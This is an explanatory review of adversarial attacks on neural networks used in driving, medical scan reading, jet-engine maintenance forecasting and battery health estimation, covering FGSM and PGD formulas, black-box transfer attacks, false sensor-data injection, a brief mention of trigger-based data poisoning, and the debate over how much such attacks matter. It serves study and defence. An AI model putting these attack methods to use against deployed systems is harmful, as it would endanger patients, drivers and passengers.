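# Adversarial attacks on deep learning in driving, medical imaging and equipment monitoring

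## What an adversarial attack is and what the attacked models do

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine learning model's input, intended to make the model give a wrong output. The change is often very small. In the best-known cases, a person sees no difference between the original photograph and the altered one, but a model that labelled the original correctly gives the altered one a different label, often with high confidence, meaning that it assigns a high probability to its answer.

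The attacked models are deep neural networks, which process their input through many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes the outcome to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights, also called parameters, on a large set of examples until the outputs mostly match the right answers. These networks now help steer cars, read medical scans, forecast machine failures and estimate how far a battery has aged. High accuracy on ordinary test data is a poor guide to how they behave on inputs chosen to make them fail.

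### The formal definition

Write $x$ for the input, a long list of numbers such as pixel brightnesses or successive sensor readings, and $f(x)$ for the model's output, which is correct to begin with. An adversarial example is an altered input $x+\delta$ for which

$$f(x+\delta)\neq f(x), \qquad \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon .$$

Here $\delta$ is the perturbation, $\varepsilon$ is the limit on its size, and the double bars stand for a measure of size. Most studies measure size by the largest change to any single entry (the max norm), so an attacker may alter every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. Others use straight-line distance, or count the entries changed, which allows large changes to a few entries. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025), a survey of the field, also separates untargeted attacks, where any wrong output will do,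 from targeted ones, where the attacker wants a particular wrong output, such as a speed limit in place of a stop sign.

The limit is a rough stand-in for "a person would not notice". Sliding a whole photograph two pixels to the left barely changes how it looks to a person, but it changes many pixels by far more than any usual $\varepsilon$ allows. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, define the attacker's power more generally as a set of allowed changes. The max-norm limit is one convenient choice of set, and they list better measures of visual similarity as future work.

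The limit is easy to interpret for images. A digital image usually stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a limit of 1 allows only the smallest change the file can record. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to limits of 16 or less, because people see such changes as slight noise if they notice them at all. Many papers rescale pixel values to run from 0 to 1, so a limit of 8 becomes 0.031.

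Sensor readings have no such common scale, because temperature, pressure and voltage come in different units. Researchers therefore normalise the readings and state the limit on the normalised values. Min, Joo and colleagues (2026), in *Generating imperceptible adversarial examples via low-frequency aware transfer attacks*, rescaled each battery voltage signal to run from −1 to 1 and allowed changes of 0.1, a twentieth of the signal's range. For a signal running from 3.0 to 4.2 volts, that would be 0.06 volts. Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics*, allowed 0.3 on normalised readings from jet engines.

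People don't check every engine reading by eye either, so stealth needs a different definition here. *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning* (Mode, Calyam and Hoque, 2019) counts an attack as stealthy if every altered reading stays between the minimum and maximum for that sensor, which an attacker can look up in the vendor's data sheet. This test is lenient, because a reading can be well within its range and still be implausible given the reading a second earlier or the one from a neighbouring sensor.

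The definition also suits models that output a label better than models that predict a number. For a label, $f(x+\delta)\neq f(x)$ means that the label changed. Mode and Hoque apply the same condition to models that predict a number, but almost any change to the input moves their output a little, so a forecast of 124.9 hours instead of 125 would satisfy it. For these models, it is more useful to ask how far the output moves within the limit and whether that is far enough to change what somebody does.

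### Where the idea came from

The phenomenon is older than deep learning. A taxonomy of attacks by the US standards agency, NIST (2025), traces it to work from 1988 and to attacks on simple linear spam filters in 2004. The name comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), who posed the optimisation problem of finding the smallest perturbation that makes a network assign a chosen label while every pixel stays within its valid range. Nobody can solve this exactly for a neural network in reasonable time, so they used an approximate numerical method. For every network and image they tried, they found an altered image that received the chosen label but that people could hardly tell from the original.

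Random noise is much less effective than a computed perturbation. When Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise to images of handwritten digits that the digits were hardly readable, about half still got the right label. Computed perturbations roughly a sixteenth as large brought accuracy to zero. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including ones with a different design or different training examples. The share that did so ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair of networks.

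*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too linearly. Researchers had first suspected nearly the opposite, that the networks were too irregular, with pockets of wrong answers scattered among the right ones. The paper also gives a method for producing adversarial examples that takes little more computation than running the network once. This made it practical to train networks on such examples as a defence, which is called adversarial training.

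### The fast gradient sign method

Training a model and attacking it both use derivatives of a loss function $J(x,y)$, which measures how far the model's output on $x$ is from the correct answer $y$. During training, backpropagation computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each pixel. The list of these responses is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\nabla_x J(x,y)$.

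The fast gradient sign method goes as follows. The attacker runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the correct label. One pass of backpropagation then gives the gradient, one number per pixel. The attacker throws away the size of each number and keeps only its sign, which tells whether brightening or darkening that pixel makes the loss rise. Finally every pixel moves by the full $\varepsilon$ in the harmful direction:

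$$x_{\text{adv}} = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big).$$

Keeping only the sign follows from the max norm, which limits the change to each pixel separately. Even a pixel that matters little can be changed by the full amount without reducing the change allowed to the others.

Goodfellow and colleagues made one deep network misclassify 89.4% of altered images of handwritten digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. They let each pixel change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a big change. They defend it on the ground that these images are essentially ink or no ink, and people still read them without trouble. On small colour photographs, which were scaled differently, a limit of 0.1 produced an error rate of 87.15%.

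### A worked example

A linear model shows why many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a model multiplies each input value by its weight, sums the results and adds a constant to get a score $s=w\cdot x+b$. It then turns the score into a probability for the right class with the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes $n=150{,}528$ inputs. Suppose also that the weights have an average absolute value of $m=0.01$ and that pixel values run from 0 to 1 in steps of $\varepsilon=1/255$.

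The attacker lowers every value whose weight is positive and raises every value whose weight is negative, each by 1/255. Every one of the 150,528 changes then pushes the score down, and the total, by the formula that Goodfellow and colleagues give, is

$$\varepsilon m n=\tfrac{1}{255}\times 0.01\times 150{,}528\approx 5.9 .$$

A confidence of 95% in the right class corresponds to a score of about 2.94. The attack changes no pixel by more than one step out of 255, but it lowers the score by 5.9 to −2.96, which corresponds to about 5% confidence in the right class and 95% in the wrong one.

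Random changes of the same size have almost no effect, because about half of the pixel changes raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. If every weight has size 0.01, choosing the direction of each pixel's change by coin flip typically shifts the score by about 0.015, nearly 400 times less than the attack does, and the confidence stays within 0.1 percentage points of 95%.

The shift is large mainly because there are so many inputs. Min and colleagues' battery models took signals of 512 voltage readings. With 512 inputs, the same weights and the same change of 1/255 to each input, the shift would be only 0.02 and the attack would fail. Smaller models may well have larger weights, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests one reason why studies of sensor data allow changes of 0.1 or 0.3 while studies of photographs allow only a few steps out of 255.

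### How real networks differ, and the repeated method

Deep networks are nonlinear. Many are piecewise linear, which means that the slope of the output is constant within a small region around an input and changes at the region's border. The gradient gives the slope only in the region where the attacker starts. Goodfellow and colleagues conjectured that this hardly matters, because designers choose network components that behave almost linearly to make training easier.

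Later tests went against the strong form of that claim. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) examined the straight line from an image to its adversarial version and found that the two lie in different linear regions, and that the line crosses more region borders than lines in random directions do. Mądry and colleagues found that effective perturbations resemble the initial gradient less and less as they grow. Kurakin and colleagues' measurements on Inception v3, an image classifier with a thousand labels, are consistent with these findings. Under the one-step method, the share of correct top answers fell by half at the smallest limits and then stayed roughly level up to a limit of 32. If the score were linear, the damage would have kept growing in proportion to the limit. The linear account therefore explains why adversarial examples exist in models with many inputs,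 and it yields an attack that works, but it does not describe how a real network behaves near an image.

The remedy for the attacker is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call this the basic iterative method:

$$x_{t+1}=\operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t+\alpha\,\operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_t,y))\big\}.$$

The attacker starts from the original image, computes the gradient and moves each pixel by a small step $\alpha$. The attacker then clips the values, moving any pixel that differs from its original value by more than $\varepsilon$ back to that limit and keeping all pixels between 0 and 255. The attacker repeats this process, computing a new gradient from the altered image each time. Kurakin and colleagues moved each pixel by 1 per step and took slightly more than $\varepsilon$ steps, enough for a pixel to reach the limit.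 This beat the one-step method when $\varepsilon$ was below 48.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong label changes the input step by step to raise the probability the model gives that label. Kurakin and colleagues used this method to cause serious errors, such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane, whereas the untargeted version might only confuse two breeds of sled dog.

Mądry and colleagues treated the repeated method as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard optimisation technique, and started it from random points within the limit. From 100,000 random starts around each of several images, the runs produced many different perturbations with very similar loss values. They concluded that an attacker who uses only gradients is unlikely to do much better, though they could not rule out rare, stronger perturbations that the search missed. PGD has since become the usual attack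 for testing models.

Both methods work on sensor data if only the loss is changed, so that it measures the error of a predicted number. Mode and Hoque took 100 steps of 0.003 to reach their limit of 0.3. An untargeted attack like this pushes a forecast in whichever direction raises the error, but someone who wanted to delay a repair would have to push it upwards.

### What the attacker knows and what the attacker can touch

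Computing a gradient requires the network's weights, and an attack by someone who has them is called a white-box attack. Under NIST's broader definition, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data. NIST calls this a very strong assumption, useful mainly for testing a system against the worst case. In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internal parameters and can at most submit inputs and observe outputs. The outputs may include confidence values, which help the attacker a good deal, or only the final label. In a grey-box attack, the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the network's design but not its weights.

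An attacker who doesn't have a model's weights can attack a different model and hope that the result carries over, which is called a transfer attack. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) collected a small set of inputs (for handwritten digits, ten images of each were enough), sent them to the target model and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. They then changed these inputs slightly in the directions where the substitute's output changed fastest, used the target to label the new inputs, and retrained the substitute, repeating the process several times. Finally, they ran an ordinary white-box attack on the substitute and submitted the results to the target. A network hosted by the company MetaMind misclassified 84.24% of them, and models hosted by Amazon and Google misclassified 96.19% and 88.94%. The researchers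 had ordered all three models for their own accounts, so the test realistically limited their knowledge of the models but not their access to them. Someone attacking a car or a hospital would first have to find a way to submit inputs, or else rely on a substitute trained without the target's labels.

Attacks also differ in where the change happens. A digital attack edits the file or the data stream. A physical attack changes an object in the world, such as a road sign, and the change reaches the model through a camera, subject to angle, light and distance. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone, and found that many still fooled the classifier, although they had not designed the perturbations to survive this process. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) used a similar procedure with perturbation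 limits from 2 to 16, but printing destroyed the plain digital perturbations, and the network classified the photographed images correctly. Attacks that accounted for printing and photographing during the calculation did work, in many cases reducing accuracy to zero. Whether perturbations survive without such preparation seems to depend on the equipment and the images. Many physical attacks instead make a large, visible change to a small area, with stickers on a sign or patterned spectacle frames on a face.

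Attacks on models that monitor machines and batteries usually use false data injection, in which the attacker alters sensor readings on their way to the model. Mode and colleagues write this as $Z=X+F$, where $X$ is the true series of readings, $F$ is the false addition and $Z$ is what the model receives. The attacker may alter readings continuously from some point on or only for a short interval, and may control all the sensors or just a few. Mode and colleagues studied an attack on 3 of 21 sensors. In *From Balance to Breach* (2025), a study of battery storage for the power grid, the attacker intercepts network traffic and can add an offset to a value, multiply it, add random noise to it or overwrite it with a constant, in every data packet or only in some.

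False data injection is a way of delivering an attack, and the injected data can be crude. *Resilient Voltage Estimation for Battery Packs Using Self-Learning Koopman Operator* (2026) describes an attack that adds a false bias of −3 volts to the reading of every module in a pack, starting 40 seconds into charging, without using gradients. Mode and Hoque describe a more refined attack, in which a device on the aircraft's internal data network records the readings, computes an adversarial example from them and feeds it back in. Results for the two kinds of attack are not interchangeable, because adding a constant requires no model, while computing gradients requires the target's weights or a good substitute.

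The attacks described here all target finished models and leave them unchanged. Data poisoning, which means tampering with the training data, happens earlier and requires access to the developer's data. It makes the finished model wrong from the start, sometimes only on inputs that contain a secret trigger pattern.

### What goes into the four kinds of model, and who acts on what comes out

Driving models take in camera images and, in many vehicles, data from lidar, a scanner that measures distances with laser pulses. They label traffic signs, draw boxes around vehicles and pedestrians and classify each one, and outline lanes. Yan and Yin also list models that predict where other road users will move and models that locate the car on a map it builds as it drives. Other software combines these outputs, plans a path and sets the steering and brakes many times a second, without human action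 unless a supervising driver steps in.

Medical imaging models take in an X-ray, a CT slice, a photograph of the skin or retina, or a microscope image of tissue. They output a probability for each finding on a list, or mark where a tumour may be. A radiologist or other clinician normally has both the image and the output when deciding on treatment or further tests, but a screening programme can use the output alone to decide whom to refer.

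Models for predictive maintenance (servicing a machine when its sensor data suggest it will soon fail, rather than on a fixed schedule) take in recent readings of temperature, pressure, speed and vibration. From these they predict the remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of operating cycles until the machine fails. The standard test case is a NASA dataset of simulated jet engines with 21 sensors each. In the system Mode and colleagues describe, the aircraft stores the readings and sends them in batches to a ground station, where the model computes the RUL. The system alerts the engine's manufacturer if the RUL falls below the permitted minimum. Overestimating the RUL leads to a missed failure, while underestimating it takes an engine out of service for unnecessary maintenance.

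Battery models usually run in or alongside the battery management system (BMS), the electronics and software that monitor and protect a pack. The state of health (SOH) is the battery's present capacity as a percentage of its capacity when new, $Q_t/Q_0\times100\%$ in Min and colleagues' notation. The state of charge (SOC) is how full the battery is, as a percentage of its present capacity. A cell that held 3.0 ampere-hours when new and can hold 2.7 today has an SOH of 90%. If it currently holds 1.35 ampere-hours, its SOC is 50%. The SOH can't be measured directly while the battery is in use, but ageing affects the voltage. At a similar charging current, an aged battery fills sooner, so its voltage rises faster. Sahoo, Hariharan and colleagues (2022), in *Transfer learning based generalized framework for state of health estimation*, used this general principle to train a neural network that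 maps measured voltage to SOH. Engineers use the estimate to decide when to inspect or replace a battery.

Driving and scan-reading models mostly classify or detect, while RUL and SOH models predict a number. There are exceptions, since some driving models estimate distances or steering angles, and Min and colleagues divided SOH into three stages of life, with borders at 94.37% and 88.33%. A maintenance system also turns a number into a category when it compares a predicted RUL with a minimum. An error of ten hours doesn't affect the decision if the forecast stays far above that minimum, but it can cancel a repair if the forecast is close to it. The same perturbation may therefore be harmless on a new engine and dangerous on a worn one. A classifier also outputs a probability with its answer, so its calibration can be checked, meaning how closely its stated confidence matches how often it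 is right. A plain RUL model outputs only a number of hours or cycles, without a probability.

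## Three views of how much these attacks matter

Researchers agree that these attacks fool models in the laboratory, but disagree about how much they matter for a car, a clinic or a jet engine. Some see a safety hazard that developers should fix before deploying a model. Sceptics think the danger is overstated, because real attackers have easier options and the system around a model keeps many of its errors from causing harm. Others use the attacks to find errors that ordinary tests miss, and care little whether anyone will ever attack a real system. The groups overlap. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper that gave adversarial examples their name, also co-wrote the main sceptical paper and one of the replies to it.

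### The attacks as a safety hazard

The first argument for this view is that the models are fragile. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson and Kohane (2018) attacked classifiers from three areas of medicine and succeeded both with and without access to the models' parameters. Years of work on defences have not removed the weakness. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that the best accuracy under attack on RobustBench, a standard test of defended image classifiers, is not much more than 70%. Mathematical guarantees exist only for narrow classes of attack, and the methods behind them don't scale to large networks.

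Fragility matters mainly because people act on the outputs. *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, a 2023 study whose attacks changed as little as one pixel, lists the possible results of a wrong reading: delayed treatment, side effects from the wrong medicine, wasted resources and, at worst, deaths. Mode and Hoque reason similarly that an inflated forecast can keep a worn jet engine flying. Min and colleagues make a similar point about batteries, where a wrong health estimate can keep a worn pack in service.

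The remaining premise is that someone will have a motive. Finlayson and Kohane argue that medicine may be uniquely exposed because fraud is profitable. *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2023 review of such attacks in ophthalmology, summarises their argument that US guidelines often require insurers to cover a procedure once a patient meets certain criteria. If a scan result is among the criteria, altering the scan can lead to a payment. The review also lists technical reasons for medicine's exposure. Experts often disagree about borderline images, so it is hard to show that a reading is wrong. Clinics take images in a standardised way, so a perturbation doesn't have to work under different lighting or from different positions. Many medical models also share the same basic design, which makes it easier to attack several at once.

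The motive for attacking cars is harder to identify. *Securing Connected & Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) calls defence against attackers crucial, but Carlini, Athalye and colleagues concede in a footnote to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that real attackers may have little financial motive to harm self-driving cars.

On this view, developers should fix vulnerabilities before deployment rather than after the first attack, because a released model stays the same and attackers can study it for as long as they like. Its proponents also consider hiding the model's details a poor defence. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about it except an easily replaced secret, such as a key. A whole fleet may also run the same model, so an attack that works on one car would probably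 work on the others.

### Gilmer and colleagues' sceptical case

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) accept that the models are fragile but question the assumptions about attackers. They criticise the many papers that propose defences against small perturbations and justify them on security grounds. They found nearly the same rules in well over fifty papers: the attacker receives an input drawn at random from the data, may change it by at most $\varepsilon$, and wins if the model errs. They then looked for real attackers who fit these rules. For this purpose, they count any input designed to cause a mistake as an adversarial example, however large the change, and sort attackers by which inputs they are free to submit.

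| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input, changed so slightly that no person could tell | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that preserves its content | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Anything that looks genuine to a person | A disguise that gets a banned visitor past face recognition while guards watch |
| Anything that carries a required content | Spam, or malware that still has to run |
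| Anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

The empty first row is the paper's main point. Stealth helped the attacker in many of the cases the paper considered, by providing deniability or delaying discovery. But an attacker who couldn't make an invisible change could still make a visible one or start from a different input.

Their best-known example is the stop sign. Many papers describe an attacker who makes tiny changes to a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. This takes expertise, and it may fail when the light, angle or model differs from what the attacker expected. The attacker could instead cover the sign with a bag or a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over works every time, in any weather, and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Wind also knocks signs over, so car makers need control systems that cope with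 missing and misread signs, and with pedestrians who wear road signs on their shirts, whether or not anyone attacks.

In other popular scenarios, the attacker also has a better option. A driver could alter a licence plate so that a traffic camera misreads it, but this may only send the photograph to a human reviewer. A spray that overexposes the plate would defeat the reviewer too. A forger could alter a cheque so that a machine reads a larger sum, but the bank will reverse the payment sooner if the image doesn't match the amount, so ordinary forgery is more attractive.

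Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Every defence they surveyed was open to this attack, since none had an error rate of zero. Many defences even raised the error rate on ordinary inputs, which made the attack easier.

Mądry and colleagues' defended classifier of handwritten digits had withstood many attacks that changed each pixel by at most 0.3, but it failed against less restricted ones. Changing only background pixels, by any amount, defeated it completely, although the digits stayed legible. Drawing a straight line across the image at a random angle also worked, taking a median of six tries to cause an error without any access to the model's weights or training data.

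Spammers, malware writers and video pirates attack real systems, and Gilmer and colleagues want researchers to study them. Easy sabotage, such as removing a sign, still endangers cars, but the remedy is a car that can handle a missing sign, whereas the defence papers offer a classifier that resists tiny changes. The argument seems to apply to sensor data too, because someone who can already rewrite the readings from a battery or an engine can simply add a constant bias. If a simple plausibility check catches crude biases, however, the attacker has a reason to make subtler changes.

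### What the surrounding system can absorb

The broader sceptical position adds two premises. One is that real attackers may have less access to a model than laboratory attackers, who often know its weights or can query it freely. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a social media site might ban a user at the first forbidden upload, which would leave an attacker very few queries.

The other is that a model's error does not necessarily cause an accident. The National Academies compare 97.0% accuracy, which they give as the best result on the ImageNet photograph benchmark, with the error rate of one in a billion that safety-critical systems commonly require. The model's error rate is 30 million times too high, and the committee says that machine learning methods alone cannot close the gap. Engineers have to build safe systems around parts that fail, for instance by adding radar and lidar for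 when the camera model is wrong. *Safety*, a chapter in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, likewise tells engineers to treat models as unreliable components. A system that tolerates a 3% error rate from its camera model may well tolerate a few more errors caused by an attacker.

A system can tolerate more errors from each safeguard if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose three detectors each miss an obstacle once in a thousand times. If their failures are unrelated, all three miss the same obstacle once in a billion times, which meets the requirement. This calculation no longer holds if an attacker finds one object that fools all three, or if thick fog impairs them all. A single model's errors may also be harmless when they are scattered over separate video frames, but dangerous when an attack makes the model wrong in every frame as the car approaches an obstacle.

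### Replies to the sceptics

A subsection of Gilmer and colleagues' paper gives one objection, from Goodfellow, who holds that the number of errors matters less for security than whether they are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. The fast gradient sign method produces only a tiny fraction of all possible inputs, yet an attacker who uses it on most undefended models will very probably get an error. Goodfellow also argues that developers should estimate how often their model will face attack, rather than assume never, which is too optimistic, or always, which is too pessimistic.

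This can be put as a break-even calculation. Let $a$ be the rise in the error rate on ordinary inputs that a defence causes, and $b$ the fall in the error rate on attacked inputs. If a share $p$ of inputs comes from attackers, the defence reduces the total number of errors when

$$p\,b>(1-p)\,a,\qquad\text{that is, when}\quad p>\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

For one defence, tested against a ten-step gradient attack, the break-even share of attacked inputs was 7.1%. If attacked and ordinary inputs were equally common, the defence would prevent about 13 errors on attacked inputs for each error it added on ordinary ones. An attack on one road sign in fourteen seems implausible, but the calculation counts all errors as equally bad. If an error that an attacker chooses does ten times the harm of an ordinary one, the break-even share falls to about 0.8%.

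Four months after Gilmer and colleagues' paper, *AdVersarial* (Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues, 2018) offered an example for the empty row of the table, software that visually detects and hides advertisements on web pages. The software runs on the user's computer, so an advertising network can extract its weights. The advertising network must get a particular advertisement through, so it can't rely on the software happening to miss a different one, and the user should notice nothing. Perturbed advertisements, logos and page content misled seven detectors with a success rate of 100%. An attack on a stop sign fits these conditions badly. Among the uses considered here, fraud with medical scans comes closest, since the scan must belong to a particular patient and a clinician may look at it.

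Carlini, Goodfellow and colleagues defend the small-perturbation test while admitting that it is highly limited and doesn't match real threats well. They argue that a model that fails the test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers, although a model that passes may fail against them too. This argument clearly holds for attackers who can make any small digital change as well as other kinds of changes. It is less certain for attackers who paint physical objects, because they cannot set individual pixels and their changes must still work when seen through a camera. The inference failed for the printed perturbations described in the previous section, which photography destroyed.

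Some readers welcomed the criticism. In *Alignment Newsletter #28* (Shah, 2018), contributor Dan H called it the year's best corrective to publicity about "doom" from adversarial examples, and described small perturbations as a simplified problem to solve before moving to realistic ones. Goodfellow had meant them as a toy problem from the start. *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, a forum post, says more bluntly that they are popular because one short equation defines them and studying them requires no knowledge of the application. By 2018, solutions to the toy problem had not carried over as hoped. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the best defences trained directly for the chosen limit and seemed not to generalise to other kinds of change.

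### Attacks as a test of reliability

Gilmer and colleagues end by suggesting that researchers present this work as a contribution to machine learning rather than security, since errors that an attacker finds "are still just errors and are worth removing if possible". People who use attacks to test reliability start from this view. They don't need to assume that anyone has a motive to attack, so the objection that an attacker could simply knock over a stop sign doesn't apply to them.

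Their main argument concerns rare failures. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion random situations. A tester who tries a million of them has a chance of

$$1-(1-10^{-9})^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.1\%$$

of seeing even one failure, so the system looks the same as one that never fails. A 95% chance of seeing a failure would take about three billion trials. An attack searches for the failure directly. If a strong attacker who is trying to make the system misbehave cannot do it, that is good evidence that chance won't do it either.

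A robustness test is only as reliable as its search for successful attacks. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that a measured score is an upper bound on true worst-case robustness, because the attack may have missed something. The score is also a conservative estimate of how the model would perform against attackers who know less. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) gives an example from the board game Go, which programs play far better than any human. Researchers trained a program until it never lost to a known adversary, an opponent built to exploit its blind spots. They then retrained the adversary against the improved program, and the retrained adversary won 92% of games. Strong average play and a perfect record against the old adversary were therefore weak evidence of how the program would do against a new attack or in the worst case.

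Safety engineers have begun to adopt this approach. *2025 AI4SE SE4AI Final Report v2.1* (2026), from SERC, a US systems engineering research centre, recommends that testers stop relying on fixed performance scores and use optimisation to search for cases that disprove a system's safety assumptions. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) made a similar argument for high-stakes uses, treating accuracy under attack as a practical proxy for the true worst case.

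### The worst case or the probability of failure

Within this camp there is a dispute about what to measure. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, set the two candidates side by side. The worst-case measure looks for the single perturbation within the limit that does most damage:

$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} J(x+\delta,y).$$

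Probabilistic robustness is the chance that the model still gives the right answer when the perturbation is random:

$$R(x,\varepsilon)=\Pr_{\delta\sim D(x),\ \|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where $D(x)$ describes which disturbances occur and how often. A score of 0.98 means that the model survives 98% of them. Zhang and colleagues consider this more relevant to medical practice, because it accepts that some failures will always exist and gives a hospital a residual risk that it can manage.

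The linear image model from the previous section shows how much the measures can differ. It fails the worst-case test, but its probabilistic robustness is effectively 100%, because coin-flip changes of the same size would have to move the score nearly 200 times as far as they typically do to change the answer.

Realistic disturbances are much harsher than coin flips. Zhang and colleagues tested two common networks on a public set of 107,180 images of bowel tissue in nine classes, using blur, colour changes and similar corruptions. The smaller network labelled 90.68% of the clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 66.03% when the images were out of focus, 62.84% and 76.83% under two kinds of brightness change, and only 40.20% under motion blur. The larger network was more accurate on clean images but barely better under motion blur, at 40.74%, and slightly worse when colour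 saturation changed. The probabilistic measure can therefore give low scores to networks that are accurate on clean images. The percentages depend on how strong the researchers made each corruption, so they are not failure rates for a clinic. To estimate those, a laboratory would also need to know how often its own microscope produces such images.

The National Academies lean toward the same view. They regard guarantees against small perturbations as useful where somebody may attack the system, but say that in most applications changes such as the weather matter more, and that simple image perturbations often cannot describe these changes. They also warn that a model built to withstand everything may be so conservative that it performs poorly. Their report's main example of a fatal perception error involved no attacker. In 2018 a woman was walking a bicycle across a road in Arizona at night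 when an Uber test car approached. The car's software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and the car braked too late.

Still, the worst case is hard to ignore. An attacker chooses the disturbance, so no fixed $D(x)$ describes the inputs an attacked model will receive. Where the requirement is at most one failure in a billion, random sampling has the problem that Carlini and colleagues describe. An attack can find such a failure but doesn't show how probable it is.

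The National Academies' proposal for test datasets combines the two ideas. Developers would divide a task into scenarios and state the harm that could result in each. They would then train the model to keep the risk, meaning harm times probability, below a set tolerance $\tau$ for every plausible mix of scenarios. If $q(s)$ is the share of scenario $s$ in a mix, $r(s)$ the chance that the model fails in it and $h(s)$ the harm, one way to write the condition is

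$$\max_{q\in Q}\ \sum_s q(s)\,r(s)\,h(s)\le\tau .$$

Everything inside the sum is probabilistic. The maximum is the worst case over mixes of conditions $Q$ that engineers consider plausible, not over pixel changes. Few people have tried anything like this. The committee, reporting on knowledge at the end of 2024, called the evaluation of whole systems that contain such models largely unexplored.

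### Where the views part

Evidence can settle much of the disagreement. If a model's confidence drops when it is under attack, a car or a clinic can set the doubtful answers aside, which strengthens the sceptics' case. The digit classifier that was wrong with an average confidence of 97.6% suggests that it may not drop. Sceptics also expect planning software, other sensors and later video frames to stop most model errors before they change what the car or plant does, whereas the hazard argument holds only if at least some get through. A radiologist who reads the scan independently may also catch a wrong output, but a mechanic who sees only a forecast has nothing to compare it with.

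Sceptics and those who see a hazard disagree about who would attack and what they would gain, but this matters little to anyone who uses attacks only as a test. The harm done by errors matters to all three groups, because it determines how rare a failure must be to be tolerable, and because a needless repair or treatment also does some harm. It also matters whether defences work. If they don't, removing the hazard before deployment means not deploying the model, or not letting it act alone. If they work but make the model worse on ordinary inputs, they are worth having only if the share of attacks is above the break-even point.

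## Whether a model's confidence gives warning of a wrong answer

On ordinary inputs, a model's confidence is often lower when its answer is wrong. In an attack, whether a wrong answer comes with lower confidence depends largely on whether the attacker tried to keep the confidence high.

### How a classifier computes its confidence

The last layer of a classifier produces one score for each label, $z_1,\dots,z_K$. The softmax function turns these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

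$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}} .$$

The label with the largest $p_k$ is the model's answer, and that $p_k$ is its confidence. Suppose a sign classifier gives "stop" a score of 4, "yield" 2 and "speed limit" 1. The exponentials of these scores are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the confidence in "stop" is 54.6/64.7, or 84%. The three probabilities add up to 100% even for a photograph of a dustbin, because the classifier has no label for "none of these".

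With two labels, the formula reduces to $1/(1+e^{-(z_1-z_2)})$. Inputs with equal scores form the model's decision boundary, where the confidence is 50%. In a linear model, the difference $z_1-z_2$ is proportional to the input's distance from that boundary, so the confidence depends only on this distance. The relation is looser in a deep network, but the same scores still determine both the label and the confidence. Training places the boundary to separate the training examples, and the formula does not account for whether that boundary is right for a new input.

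An attack moves the input across the model's decision boundary. If the attacker stops just beyond it, the model gives the wrong answer with barely more than 50% confidence, and a simple confidence threshold would catch it. If the attacker keeps going to the perturbation limit, confidence in the wrong answer rises, as with the linear image model that went from 95% confidence in the right class to 95% in the wrong one.

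### Calibration, and why it doesn't bind an attacker

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right:

$$\Pr\big[f(x)=y \mid \text{confidence}=c\big]=c .$$

For example, a model might read 1,000 scans, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 70% confidence. If it gets 570 of the first group and 240 of the second right, its accuracy is 95% on the first, matching its confidence, and 60% on the second, 10 points below its confidence. The usual summary, the expected calibration error (ECE), is the average of these gaps weighted by group size, which here is $0.6\times0+0.4\times0.10=0.04$.

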